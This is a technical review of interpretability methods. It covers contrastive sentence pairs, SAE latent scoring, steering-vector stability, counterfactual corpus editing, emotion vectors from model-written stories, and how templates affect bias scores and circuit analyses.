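Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, ranked latents this way for 99 properties of English and 46 of Chinese, from the past tense to politeness, and then intervened on some of the latents they found. For each property, people wrote five sentence pairs, language models expanded them to 50, and people edited and reviewed the results. In each pair, one sentence has the property and the other is a minimal edit that removes it, such as "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse" for the linking verb "be". They used Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE for each of its 32 layers.

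For every latent, they computed the average difference over the pairs and kept the quarter with the largest absolute values. They then ranked the survivors by consistency. They counted a latent as "on" in a sentence if its activation reached its median over the whole corpus, and calculated two proportions:

- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of pairs in which the latent is on in the sentence with the property, among pairs where it is off in the sentence without it.
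- The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of pairs in which the latent is off in the sentence without the property, among pairs where it is on in the sentence with it.

The Feature Representation Confidence (FRC) is the harmonic mean of PS and PN, 2·PS·PN/(PS + PN), which is low if either is low. Suppose, hypothetically, that a latent is on in 40 of the 50 sentences with the property and in the partners of five of those 40, but in no other sentences. Removing the property turns the latent off in 35 of the 40 sentences where it was on, so PN is 35/40, or 0.88. The latent is off in 45 of the sentences without the property, and adding the property turns it on in 35 of them, so PS is 35/45, or 0.78. The FRC is 0.82.

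GPT-4o then classified each of the ten top-ranked latents as matching the property or not, based on where the latent was active. Three linguists reviewed 290 of these classifications and agreed with 279. The matching latents had average FRCs of 0.75 to 0.82 for English, depending on the area of grammar, and 0.64 to 0.86 for Chinese.

An earlier version of the study, *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (2025), covered 18 properties and reported the scores of individual latents. It used two kinds of contrasting sentence. For the plural in "I like these books", one kind changes only the noun, giving the ungrammatical "I like these book", and the other also changes the determiner, giving "I like this book". Using both is a sensible precaution, because a latent that responded to grammatical errors could separate the first pair but not the second. Eight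 of the 18 latents had a perfect FRC, and the lowest was 82%, for metaphor.

Jing and colleagues chose these latents from very large dictionaries using the same sentences they scored them on, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated. A separate check is more convincing. The past-tense latent was active in all 80 past-tense sentences and in none of the control sentences with words ending in "-er", "-ing", "-less" or "-ness", so it isn't a general detector of word endings.

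PS and PN, which Jing and colleagues call causal probabilities, are causal in the sense that editing the text changes the latent, but they don't show that the latent changes what the model writes. To test this, the researchers set latents to 10 (enhancement) or 0 (ablation) while the model generated text. People couldn't easily see the effect of changing one latent, so GPT-4o judged whether the property had become more or less prominent than in the unmodified output. As a control, the researchers made the same changes to random latents in the same layer.

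The second index, Feature Intervention Confidence (FIC), combines the two tests. Let T be the success rate with the chosen latents and B the rate with random ones. Then

enhancement effect = (T − B) / (1 − B)

ablation effect = (T − B) / T

and the FIC is the harmonic mean of the two effects. For politeness, enhancement succeeded 60% of the time against 32% for random latents, an effect of 0.28/0.68 = 0.41. Ablation succeeded 44% of the time against 20%, an effect of 0.24/0.44 = 0.55. The FIC is 0.47, or 46.9 on a scale of 100. The table sets the results beside the FRCs from the earlier version. Causality has no FRC here because the latent they list for the intervention is not the one they had scored.

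| Property | FRC | Enhancement, chosen/random | Ablation, chosen/random | FIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 100 | 12% / 4% | 48% / 44% | 8.3 |
| Politeness | 98.1 | 60% / 32% | 44% / 20% | 46.9 |
| Linking verb | 92.4 | 52% / 24% | 48% / 40% | 22.9 |
| Simile | 92.2 | 72% / 52% | 48% / 52% | 6.9 |
| Causality | – | 32% / 20% | 40% / 36% | 12.0 |

The past-tense latent has a perfect FRC but almost no measurable influence on the output. With 50 trials per property, the difference between 48% and 44% is about two texts. Enhancing the latent increased the number of past-tense forms in one example, but the text was close to gibberish. Four latents are too few to estimate a correlation between the indices, but they are enough to show that a high FRC doesn't guarantee a high FIC.

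The FIC also replaces any negative effect with half its absolute value, so that the score does not fall to zero. Ablating the simile latents worked less often than ablating random ones, but this negative effect enters the score as a small positive number, and a worse failure would have raised the FIC.

Jing and colleagues concluded that all the features they tested had clear causal effects, but that seems too strong for ablation, where only politeness stands out. They suggest that other latents compensate when one is missing. To test combinations, they changed up to four related latents in one layer, with 200 trials each of enhancement and ablation for simile and for politeness. This added little beyond the effect of changing random latents. If other latents do compensate, they may be in other layers.

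### How many pairs are enough

Braun measured how quickly steering vectors, computed as differences in means, stabilize. He used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a chatbot's conduct. One question offers a choice between $10 now and $100 after a week. Each pair contains the same question with a different answer filled in, and the activation comes from the answer token.

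For each behaviour, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then compared it with vectors computed from smaller random samples of those pairs. He measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For most behaviours, it was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the samples overlap with the reference set.

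The variance formula explains why behaviours differ in how many pairs they need. Suppose each pair's difference is a shared vector plus independent noise, and the squared length of the noise is on average k times that of the shared vector. Averaging n pairs divides k by n, so the cosine similarity between the average and the shared vector is roughly

1 / √(1 + k/n)

In Braun's data, a single difference vector was typically about twice as long as the average difference vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest, so k is about 3 for the easiest and at least 15 for the hardest. With ten pairs, the formula gives 0.88 for the easy behaviours and at most 0.63 for the hard ones. With 100 pairs, it gives 0.99 and at most 0.93. Consistent with this, Braun found that the vectors for easily steered behaviours settled faster.

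Newer models can need fewer examples for a practical effect. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studies reasoning models that often fail to finish their answers after many of their weights are removed to save computation. In one such model, steering raised the share of finished answers on a coding benchmark from 34% to between 53% and 58%, and 50 examples per group worked about as well as 100 or the full set.

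The number of pairs needed may also depend on the layer. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) recomputed probe directions for moral concepts on 200 random resamples of the data. Their average cosine similarity with the original directions was 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers and above 0.80 in the later layers.

A ranked list of features is less stable than an average. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits of SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B and combines their directions into steering vectors. When the contrasting examples were randomly redrawn, the new vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 with the earlier ones, but only 58% to 77% of the connections between latents that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Several latents can point in similar directions, so exchanging one for another barely changes the sum. A claim that a particular latent represents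 plurals therefore needs a check that the latent still ranks highly on resampled pairs.

### Stable vectors that steer badly

A stable steering vector can still be unreliable. Braun found that adding the vector made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative for about a third of test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 behaviours, even though each vector was computed from 250 pairs, which was enough for most of them to stabilise.

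Two measurements on the training pairs predicted which behaviours would steer badly. One was agreement between pairs, which Braun measured as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the overall average. Where the differences pointed in many directions, steering had smaller effects and backfired more often. The other was how well the average direction separated the two groups of activations. Braun projected each activation onto that direction and computed

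d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((v₁ + v₂)/2)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average scores of the groups and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. A higher d′ means less overlap, and it went with larger and more reliable effects. Both results are correlations in one model. Braun suggests that a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents some behaviours, which would explain both the disagreement between pairs and the bad steering.

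*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports, by contrast, that the separation between positive and negative examples predicts steering success poorly. The two findings may be compatible, because that paper considered the raw size of the difference, while d′ divides the difference by the spread. Raw size is misleading in small samples, where noise that hasn't averaged out makes the average difference larger. In that study too, the raw difference shrank with more examples, while steering improved.

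Pairs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some of which added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. With instructions and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95 for most behaviours. But the vectors from these prompts steered no better than the others, and across all seven kinds of prompt, 29% to 43% of test questions moved the wrong way. The differences probably converged so quickly partly because every pair for a behaviour contained the same two contrasting instructions.

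## Making pairs from natural or machine-written text

Templates give researchers close control, but they produce sentences that hardly anyone would write. To get pairs that look more like ordinary text, researchers can edit sentences from a corpus, search a corpus for pairs it already contains, or have a language model write two matching texts. All three methods give up some control and introduce new sources of error, such as parser mistakes or patterns typical of the model's writing.

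### Editing corpus sentences

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) edits Spanish sentences to study grammatical gender and number. Spanish articles and adjectives agree with their noun, so changing a noun often requires changing those words too. For example, the feminine version of "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") is "La programadora talentosa escribió el código".

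Their algorithm uses a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In this sentence, the first "el" and "talentoso" depend on "programador", while the second "el" depends on "código". The algorithm works down the tree, and when it reaches a noun it can change, it copies the sentence and gives the noun the other gender or number. It then changes the articles and adjectives that depend on that noun, but not the "el" before "código". If the noun is a subject and its number changes, the algorithm also changes the verb, from "escribió" to "escribieron". Amini and colleagues call the result a naturalistic counterfactual, because it shows what a real sentence would have looked like with one property changed.

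Some nouns cannot be edited this way. "Puente" ("bridge") is always masculine, so there is no feminine version to compare it with. Positivity is the requirement in causal inference that every item could take either value of the property. To meet it, Amini and colleagues changed the gender only of nouns for people and animals. The training and development sets of their larger corpus have 21,294 nouns whose grammatical number they could change, but only 1,232 whose gender they could change.

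### The average treatment effect

Write r(g, ℓ, z) for the activation at a noun with gender g and dictionary form ℓ in context z. The effect of gender on one noun in one sentence is

Δ(ℓ, z) = r(masculine, ℓ, z) − r(feminine, ℓ, z)

One of these activations comes from the original sentence and the other from the edited copy. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average of Δ over the nouns and contexts of the language. With N sentences from a corpus, the estimate is

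ATE ≈ [Δ(ℓ₁, z₁) + Δ(ℓ₂, z₂) + … + Δ(ℓ_N, z_N)] / N

This is the difference in means for paired sentences, so the shared context largely cancels, as it does with templates. Without edited copies, a researcher could only subtract the average activation for sentences with feminine nouns from the average for sentences with masculine ones. Suppose masculine gender adds 1 to some entry of the activation and the topic of childbirth adds 3. If 20% of the feminine sentences and none of the masculine ones are about childbirth, the unpaired difference is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while the paired estimate is 1.

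Amini and colleagues computed both the paired and unpaired estimates on two treebanks, which are corpora annotated with dependency trees. In the language model BERT, the paired estimates from the two treebanks pointed in nearly the same direction, while the unpaired estimates agreed less.

They also tested whether the average effect describes individual sentences. They hid a word from RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, added the estimated effect to the activation there, and compared the resulting predictions with the model's predictions for the edited sentence. For gender, the paired estimate closed 59% of the gap at the noun, and the unpaired one closed 54%. For number, the paired estimate closed 56%, and the unpaired one closed 59%. Pairing made the estimates more stable across corpora but hardly improved these predictions.

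### What the gender probes had learned

Amini and colleagues then trained probes to predict a noun's gender from the activation at either the noun or a token representing the whole sentence. For the sentence-level probes, they used the special sentence token in BERT and RoBERTa and the last token in GPT-2. These probes were more than 90% accurate on unaltered text, but their accuracy fell to about 60%, not far above chance, when the test set also included the counterfactuals. The probes at the noun were nearly perfect on unaltered text and lost much less accuracy.

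The sentence-level probes had evidently relied on clues other than the noun's gender. In ordinary text, a sentence about giving birth usually has a feminine subject, so a probe can do well by detecting the topic. Once every sentence appears in both genders, a probe that used only the context would give both versions the same answer and be right exactly half the time.

Context may not explain the whole drop. In the larger corpus, about 84% of the nouns that could change gender were masculine, so a probe that always answered "masculine" would score about 84% on such data and 50% after the edits. The edited sentences were also unlike anything in the probes' training data. When Amini and colleagues added counterfactuals to that data, accuracy rose considerably but stayed well below the original level, so unfamiliar sentences explain only part of the drop.

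### Are templates biased and edited sentences unbiased?

Amini and colleagues argue that templates give biased estimates of the ATE and that edited natural sentences give unbiased ones. They reason that the average over a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the population average, and that template sentences are not a random sample of Spanish.

A treebank is a random sample only of the kind of text it contains, so it could also give a biased estimate of how a model represents gender in conversations with a chatbot. Templates can give an unbiased estimate for sentences of their own form, which may be all a study of one construction needs. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow set of structures can be a deliberate choice.

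As evidence, they report that the ATE from templates had a low cosine similarity to the ATE from treebanks. But they machine-translated their templated sentences from English, and set the gender by using "the handsome developer" for a man and "the pretty developer" for a woman. If the Spanish translations also used different adjectives, the pairs differed in more than gender, which could explain some of the disagreement.

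The edits also have to be correct. A native speaker judged 73 of 100 sampled counterfactuals grammatical (95% confidence interval: 64% to 82%). Treebanks come with dependency trees, but ordinary text would have to be parsed first, and the parser's mistakes would add to these errors.

Even a grammatical edit can produce an odd sentence. From "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The woman gave birth to 6 babies"), the algorithm makes "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés", in which a man gives birth. Amini and colleagues accept such sentences because they break the link between gender and topic. However, the model's activations may also reflect the oddness. Suppose it adds a vector o to the activation in every edited sentence. If the original noun was masculine, the edited copy is the feminine one and the difference is Δ − o. If the original was feminine, the difference is Δ + o. With a share m of masculine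 originals, the estimate becomes

ATE − (2m − 1)·o

About two thirds of o remains in the estimate at m = 0.84, and none remains at m = 0.5. Amini and colleagues found similar results with a balanced version of their data, so oddness probably had little effect on the results here. The problem would be worse in a corpus where nearly every original had the same value.

Their claim therefore seems right for the population their corpus represents, as long as the edits are good, but it doesn't follow that edited sentences are a better choice for every target.

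### RuBLiMP: pairs from Russian books, news and Wikipedia

Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024) built *RuBLiMP*, a grammar benchmark of 45,000 Russian pairs in 45 paradigms, by editing corpus sentences. They collected sentences of 6 to 50 tokens from Wikipedia, Wikinews and digitised books and ran them through a parser. Hand-written rules then found suitable sentences and made them ungrammatical. One rule replaces "never" with "ever" in sentences like "He never goes to the theatre". As with *BLiMP*, the pairs are better suited to scoring than to patching.

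The gain in variety is large. CLAMS, an older benchmark, has about 40,000 templated Russian pairs, but their grammatical sentences contain only 126 different tokens and 70 syntactic patterns. *RuBLiMP* has 86,500 different tokens and 24,600 patterns. Linguistics students accepted about 94% of a sample of 2,350 *RuBLiMP* pairs. By contrast, when Taktasheva and colleagues examined the Russian part of CLAMS by hand, they judged 20% of the pairs implausible and found that another 15% did not isolate the intended property.

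The result is still not a random sample of Russian, because the rules skip ambiguous word forms and cover only certain constructions. They are limited this way because many changes to a Russian sentence produce another acceptable sentence.

If a Wikipedia sentence was in a model's training data, the model may assign it a higher probability than the altered version because it memorized the original. Newly generated sentences mostly avoid this problem. Taktasheva and colleagues screened for it with MIN-K% PROB, which averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a sentence, in this case the least likely 60%. A high average suggests that the sentence was in the training data, because even its least likely tokens were easy to predict. For each paradigm, they kept 1,000 pairs whose grammatical sentence passed the screening for all 25 models in the study.

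Accuracy was on average 6.9 percentage points lower on the screened pairs than on a random selection of pairs, and the largest drop was 12 points. Accuracy rose for only two models, both of which scored close to chance.

It is hard to say how much of this drop is due to memorised sentences. A sentence with rare words also gets a low average, whether or not the model has seen it, so the screening may have selected harder sentences. Taktasheva and colleagues acknowledge this. The screening also leaves feature searches with text that has unusually low probability under the models, and is therefore less like what they would write.

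Other benchmarks extract complete pairs from existing text. Taktasheva and colleagues list a Japanese benchmark with 331 pairs from articles, and two drawn from language learners' writing, a Norwegian one with 99,100 pairs and a Swedish one with 4,800. Learners' texts can supply many realistic errors, but the researcher cannot choose which errors they contain.

### Stories written by a language model

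Researchers can use grammar rules to turn "programador" into "programadora", and a language model for changes that rules can't make, such as turning a calm story into a desperate one. They can give the model a narrow task, such as adding Markdown to an existing answer or rewriting a chat prompt in the format of a test, or let it write freely.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used freely written stories to find directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. They had the model write 12 stories of about a paragraph each for every combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, physical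 sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting.

The researchers then ran the model on the stories and averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Let m(e) be the average over all stories for emotion e, and let M be the average over all emotions. The first step is

d(e) = m(e) − M

which removes what the stories have in common. The second step uses a set of neutral dialogues. The researchers computed the main directions along which activations varied in these dialogues, p₁, p₂ and so on, until the directions accounted for half of the variance. They then removed those directions from each difference:

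v(e) = d(e) − [d(e)·p₁]p₁ − [d(e)·p₂]p₂ − …

The result, v(e), is the emotion vector. The second step is meant to remove variation unrelated to emotion, although the main findings held without it.

Topics serve the same purpose as sentence frames. Every emotion appears with every topic, so a vector for desperation should not simply represent evictions. But the stories on a topic share no fixed wording, and Sofroniew and colleagues say the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

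They therefore checked the vectors on other text. In a large collection of documents and chats, each vector was most active on passages that fitted its emotion. They also went back to a template, "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", and changed only the number. The vectors' activity varied with the dose, which a difference in vocabulary could not explain. To test steering, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and calculated an Elo rating for each, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

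### What free wording gives up

Machine-written pairs can be only loosely matched. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) uses 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories on 1,000 subjects to measure how interpretable an SAE's latents are. GPT-4.1 described each subject in an extreme form and then its exact opposite. It wrote a story from the first description and rewrote that story to fit the second.

In the pair for "computer", one story is about the "Apex Computer", which wakes in a "data metropolis" and solves cosmic and genetic mysteries. The other is about a "Null Device" sitting idle in a dusty corner. The devices differ in power and usefulness, as intended, but the stories also differ in setting, mood and amount of activity.

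*CE-Bench* averages each latent's activation over each story, takes the absolute difference between the two averages and, after rescaling, uses the largest value as the contrast score. The latent with that value could represent computing power, but it could also represent dust or failure. This ambiguity would matter a great deal to someone who took the top latent as the feature for computers, but it matters less for comparing whole SAEs, which is the benchmark's purpose. Its final scores, which also include other measurements, correlated at about 0.71 with those of an established benchmark.

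When the two texts in a pair are worded freely, their words and word positions do not match. Researchers therefore cannot compare activations token by token, and the words' contributions do not cancel within a pair. Length, tone and events can also change along with the property being studied, and a researcher who reads a few dozen stories may not notice a small but consistent difference.

Vocabulary is probably the most serious of these problems. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested whether emotions can be recovered from stories without a language model reading them. He used static word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with. Averaging these over a story discards word order and context. The stories came from a replication in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote about 12 emotions using Sofroniew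 and colleagues' prompt.

The averages were enough to separate each emotion from the other 11 on new topics, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen story with the emotion scores higher than one without it, so chance is 0.5. Even the static vector for the emotion's name, a direction built without any stories, reached 0.75 to 0.80. Forbidding the word "sad" does not remove the words that usually accompany sadness. The small model also often named an emotion despite the rule, which accounted for nearly all of the 493 texts the replication discarded out of 1,300.

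Barenholtz's findings show that success at classifying emotions in new stories is weak evidence for anything beyond vocabulary, even when the stories never name the emotion. He does not conclude that language models have no concept of emotion. Static vectors cannot explain the test with changing doses or the steering results.

Claude's writing habits add to this problem. Sofroniew and colleagues published five example stories each for "nervous" and "surprised". In two of the "nervous" stories, someone wipes their palms on their jeans, and in two of the "surprised" stories, a character's jaw goes slack. If Claude describes surprise this way much more often than people do, part of the vector for surprise may represent slack jaws.

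### Changing the writer

To measure how much the model that writes the stories affects the results, researchers have to vary it separately from the model whose activations they study. The original stories were not public, so *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) used 205,200 new ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and took the activations from a Gemma model. Although these were different models, only one wrote stories, so the study cannot measure the effect of the writing model.

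van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, crossed two writers with two readers. Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, two small open models, each wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and each model then read both sets. This gave four sets of emotion vectors at every layer.

They tested whether the vectors are organised like human ratings of emotion words. Psychologists often rate emotions on valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or activated they are). In Claude, the direction along which the emotion vectors varied most had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the direction with the next most variation had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. The table gives the highest correlation van der Ben and colleagues found at any layer.

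| Reader | Human rating | Stories by Apertus | Stories by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Valence | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemma | Valence | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Apertus | Arousal | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Arousal | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Valence appeared regardless of which model wrote the stories. For arousal, the correlation was about twice as high with Gemma's stories as with Apertus's, and the difference was nearly the same whichever model read them. Apertus itself had a higher correlation with Gemma's stories, so the difference can't be explained by each model representing its own writing best. A researcher who had only Apertus's stories might have concluded that neither model organises emotions by arousal.

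The study does not show which property of the stories was responsible. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, but they did not test this. Apertus's stories were also longer, averaging about 215 words compared with 144 for Gemma's. With nine stories per emotion and 100 topics in total, the emotions cannot all have had the same topics, so differences between topics may not have averaged out as well as in the original study.

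Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, found a similar pattern with more models writing the stories and more models reading them. They used four sets of images and stories written by three language models to extract vectors for six emotions from three models that process both text and images. They measured how similar each emotion's vector was to every other, then correlated these patterns between conditions. The median correlation was 0.95 when the source was the same and the model differed, and 0.66 when the model was the same and the source differed. The second comparison includes changes from stories to images and between sets of images, so it overstates the effect of changing only the writer. One set of face photographs accounted for much of the largest differences. Valence was again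 more stable than arousal.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured the writer's influence on many more properties. They used about two million stories by two large models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-v4-flash, to cover 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception. To regain some of the control that free wording gives up, they had the model write a shared setup for each pair of stories and then use it to write one story for each concept. The stories were in five languages and ten genres and cost about $500 in total.

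For each pair of concepts, the researchers computed a difference in means from one writer's stories and used it to classify the other writer's stories. The vectors transferred almost perfectly, with a median AUC of 0.993 to 0.998 in the three models tested. The two writers' vectors still differed somewhat in direction, with a median cosine similarity of about 0.87. The median was about 0.95 between the vector from one language and the vector from the other four, and about 0.92 for genres.

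Sampling error cannot explain the difference between writers, because vectors from two random halves of the stories, with 500 per concept in each, had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Changing the writer seems to have altered the vectors more than changing the language from English to Chinese would, even though the classification scores hardly changed. A vector can include some of a writer's habits and still separate another writer's stories if enough of it represents the intended concept.

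The more similar the words in the stories for two opposing concepts, the more stories it also took to get a stable vector. Truthfulness and lying were among the slowest 5% of pairs to stabilize in every model, as were loyalty and betrayal. For properties like these, a small pilot set may give a vector that separates stories fairly well but whose direction is still unreliable. With eight stories per concept, the median AUC across all pairs was already 0.81 to 0.93, but two independently computed vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47.

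Scherbakov and colleagues also searched real conversations and web pages for the texts that scored highest on each concept. Another language model then checked the passages where the vector was most active. It found at least one clear example for every pair of concepts, but only about half of the top-ranked texts contained a passage that clearly expressed the intended concept.

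## What happens when the template is changed

Comparing stories by different writers showed how much of an emotion vector depended on the writer. The equivalent check for templated sentences is to keep the task the same and change the template. If a circuit for subject-verb agreement works in only one template, calling it the model's agreement circuit is an overstatement.

### Counting templates as well as sentences

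Suppose a researcher measures something on every sentence, such as how far an ablation shifts the verb, and reports the average. Each measurement is the overall mean, plus an amount common to all sentences from the same template, plus an amount peculiar to that sentence. With T templates and n sentences from each, the error variance of the average is

(between-template variance)/T + (item variance)/(Tn)

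If both variances are 1 and the budget is 1,000 sentences, two templates of 500 sentences each give a squared standard error of 1/2 + 1/1,000 = 0.501. Fifty templates of 20 sentences each give 1/50 + 1/1,000 = 0.021. The standard error falls from 0.71 to 0.14 for the same number of sentences.

Four sentences from four different templates would give a variance of 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, about the same as the 1,000 sentences from two templates. Another million sentences from those two templates would still leave the variance at 0.5. A researcher who treated the 1,000 sentences as independent would estimate the variance at roughly 0.002, which is hundreds of times too low.

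The formula assumes that the templates are random draws from all the frames the claim is about. Researchers usually write only a handful, often by varying the first one, so the true variance may be higher than 0.021. The effect depends on the between-template variance, which nobody can estimate from a single template. If the between-template variance were 0.01 instead of 1, two templates would give a variance of 0.006, and writing more would help little.

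### Rewording tests of social bias

In tests of social bias, results can differ greatly between templates. One benchmark for stereotypes about occupations has about two million items, all from one template. Each item pairs a premise like "An accountant bought a coat" with a hypothesis like "A woman bought a coat", and the model judges whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. The right answer is always "neutral", because the premise gives no information about gender.

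In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded this template and others by changing the tense, switching to the passive or adding a phrase, while keeping the essential meaning. A small group of experts reviewed the new versions. They then tested RoBERTa, a 2019 model, on four tasks. Putting the accountant template into the passive reversed the difference between female and male items in the share judged neutral, from −0.114 to 0.175. The difference in the average probability of "neutral" shrank by 81%, from −0.037 to an average of 0.007 over three rewordings.

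The largest increase, 162%, came from a fill-in-the-blank test with the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]". With the original wording, RoBERTa associated 21% of negative traits more strongly with men than with women. The average over four rewordings was 55%. The 162% is the relative rise in this percentage, not in bias, since 50% would mean no overall lean. Results also varied widely between rewordings, with 71% for "was" and 3% for "can be described as".

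On the sentiment task, the model rated sentences about men as significantly more positive under six of the seven original templates. Of 40 rewordings, 13 changed the result. Nine of these removed a significant bias towards men, three introduced one, and the remaining rewording reversed the bias.

*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) reports similarly fragile results for BERT-large, another older model. One type of template detected no bias, while another gave scores of about 1.6 to 2.5 on the same traits.

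In more recent models, rewording seems to change the size of a bias more than its direction. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared five equivalent wordings in eight models. Each model's scores varied by 5 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. Some of this variation is chance, since three identical prompts gave differing results on 6.3% of the test units, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings.

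In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a benchmark for Bangladesh, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings. Every model's score stayed positive, but in Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models under one wording and the most biased under another. (Some of its runs used different software, which may have contributed.)

Rewording can also change which questions a model answers. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), models rated places on subjective topics such as intelligence. Bias was no weaker under the original wording in either of the two closed models tested, so there was no sign that developers had trained them to pass that template. But when the researchers reversed the rating scale, GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate on intelligence rose from 10% to 61% for places given as coordinates, so an average over the remaining answers covers far fewer places.

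Reward models are an exception to the pattern that results keep their direction when the template changes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) first tested five of them with templates that looked little like the chats they were trained on. Adding instructions that matched the task changed the sign of two models' anti-stereotype scores. It also raised accuracy on pairs testing commonsense morality from 39–89% to at least 96%, so many of the earlier errors came from the template rather than from a lack of ability.

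### Circuits that depend on the template

Averaging over more templates makes a bias score more reliable. It is less obvious what to do if the model processes each template differently.

Much of the evidence comes from the indirect-object task, in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. Its templates used 100 first names and a short list of common places and objects, all one token long so that positions would line up. The proposed algorithm is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. If the model does this, the same circuit should handle every wording.

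Wu and colleagues tested this assumption in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Besides the indirect-object task, they used subject-verb agreement and a "greater-than" task, in which "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" needs an ending above 45. For each task they took 1,000 sentences, found a separate circuit for each one, and compared the circuits in pairs. Their measure of overlap was the Jaccard index:

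overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 50 in common, have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. If each circuit were a random fraction p of the model's connections, the expected overlap would be about p/(2 − p), which is 0.026 when each circuit contains 5% of the connections.

Circuits for sentences from the same template were very similar in most cases, while circuits for different templates differed. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the agreement templates fell into two groups that shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues conclude that models use different circuits for different templates. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because nobody can list every template.

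However, the agreement templates differ in more than wording. In "The author from the senators", the model has to keep track of the subject's number across another noun. In "The teachers that the parent", the subject of the next verb is the last word, "parent". The two frames therefore plausibly need different connections even if the model represents number in a single way. The other two tasks are weaker evidence, because the greater-than example is a single frame and the indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small still fell short of the faithfulness standard with 6,000 connections, about 20% of the total.

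Wu and colleagues also looked at whether training could make a model use one circuit for all templates. Most weights in a sparse model are zero, which might leave no room for redundant circuits. They compared sparse and ordinary models for Python code on two tasks: closing a string with the right quotation mark, and predicting what follows "else" or "elif". For the sparse and ordinary models closest in overall performance, average circuit overlap between templates on the quotation task was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one. On the other task, it was 0.39 in both.

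Among the sparse models, those with fewer non-zero weights had more overlap between circuits found with different templates for the same task. But overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the increase may come from components used for several tasks rather than from a single method for each task.

Some rewordings hardly affect a circuit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions in prompts that ask Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B to rate text. This changed the circuits about as much as resampling the data did. In one case, the circuits for the original and reworded prompts had an overlap of 0.75, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for circuits from two halves of the same data. Rewording an instruction is probably a milder change than using a new sentence structure.

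### Different circuits that do the same work

Low overlap shows that a search selected different connections, but not necessarily that it found different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes the two. In its main task, copying, a model receives a sequence of unrelated words, then the beginning of the sequence again, and has to supply the word that came next the first time. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a control mixture. With three samples per condition and five Pythia models, they obtained 75 circuits.

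The circuits differed considerably. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37. Circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.39, so most of the variation did not come from word frequency.

The researchers then took the connections common to all five conditions and added those the search had selected for only one band. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band they were selected for. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed 99% of the gap between the common connections and the full circuits. The researchers also replaced the activation at the last position with one from a sequence in another band. In the same four models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the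 time.

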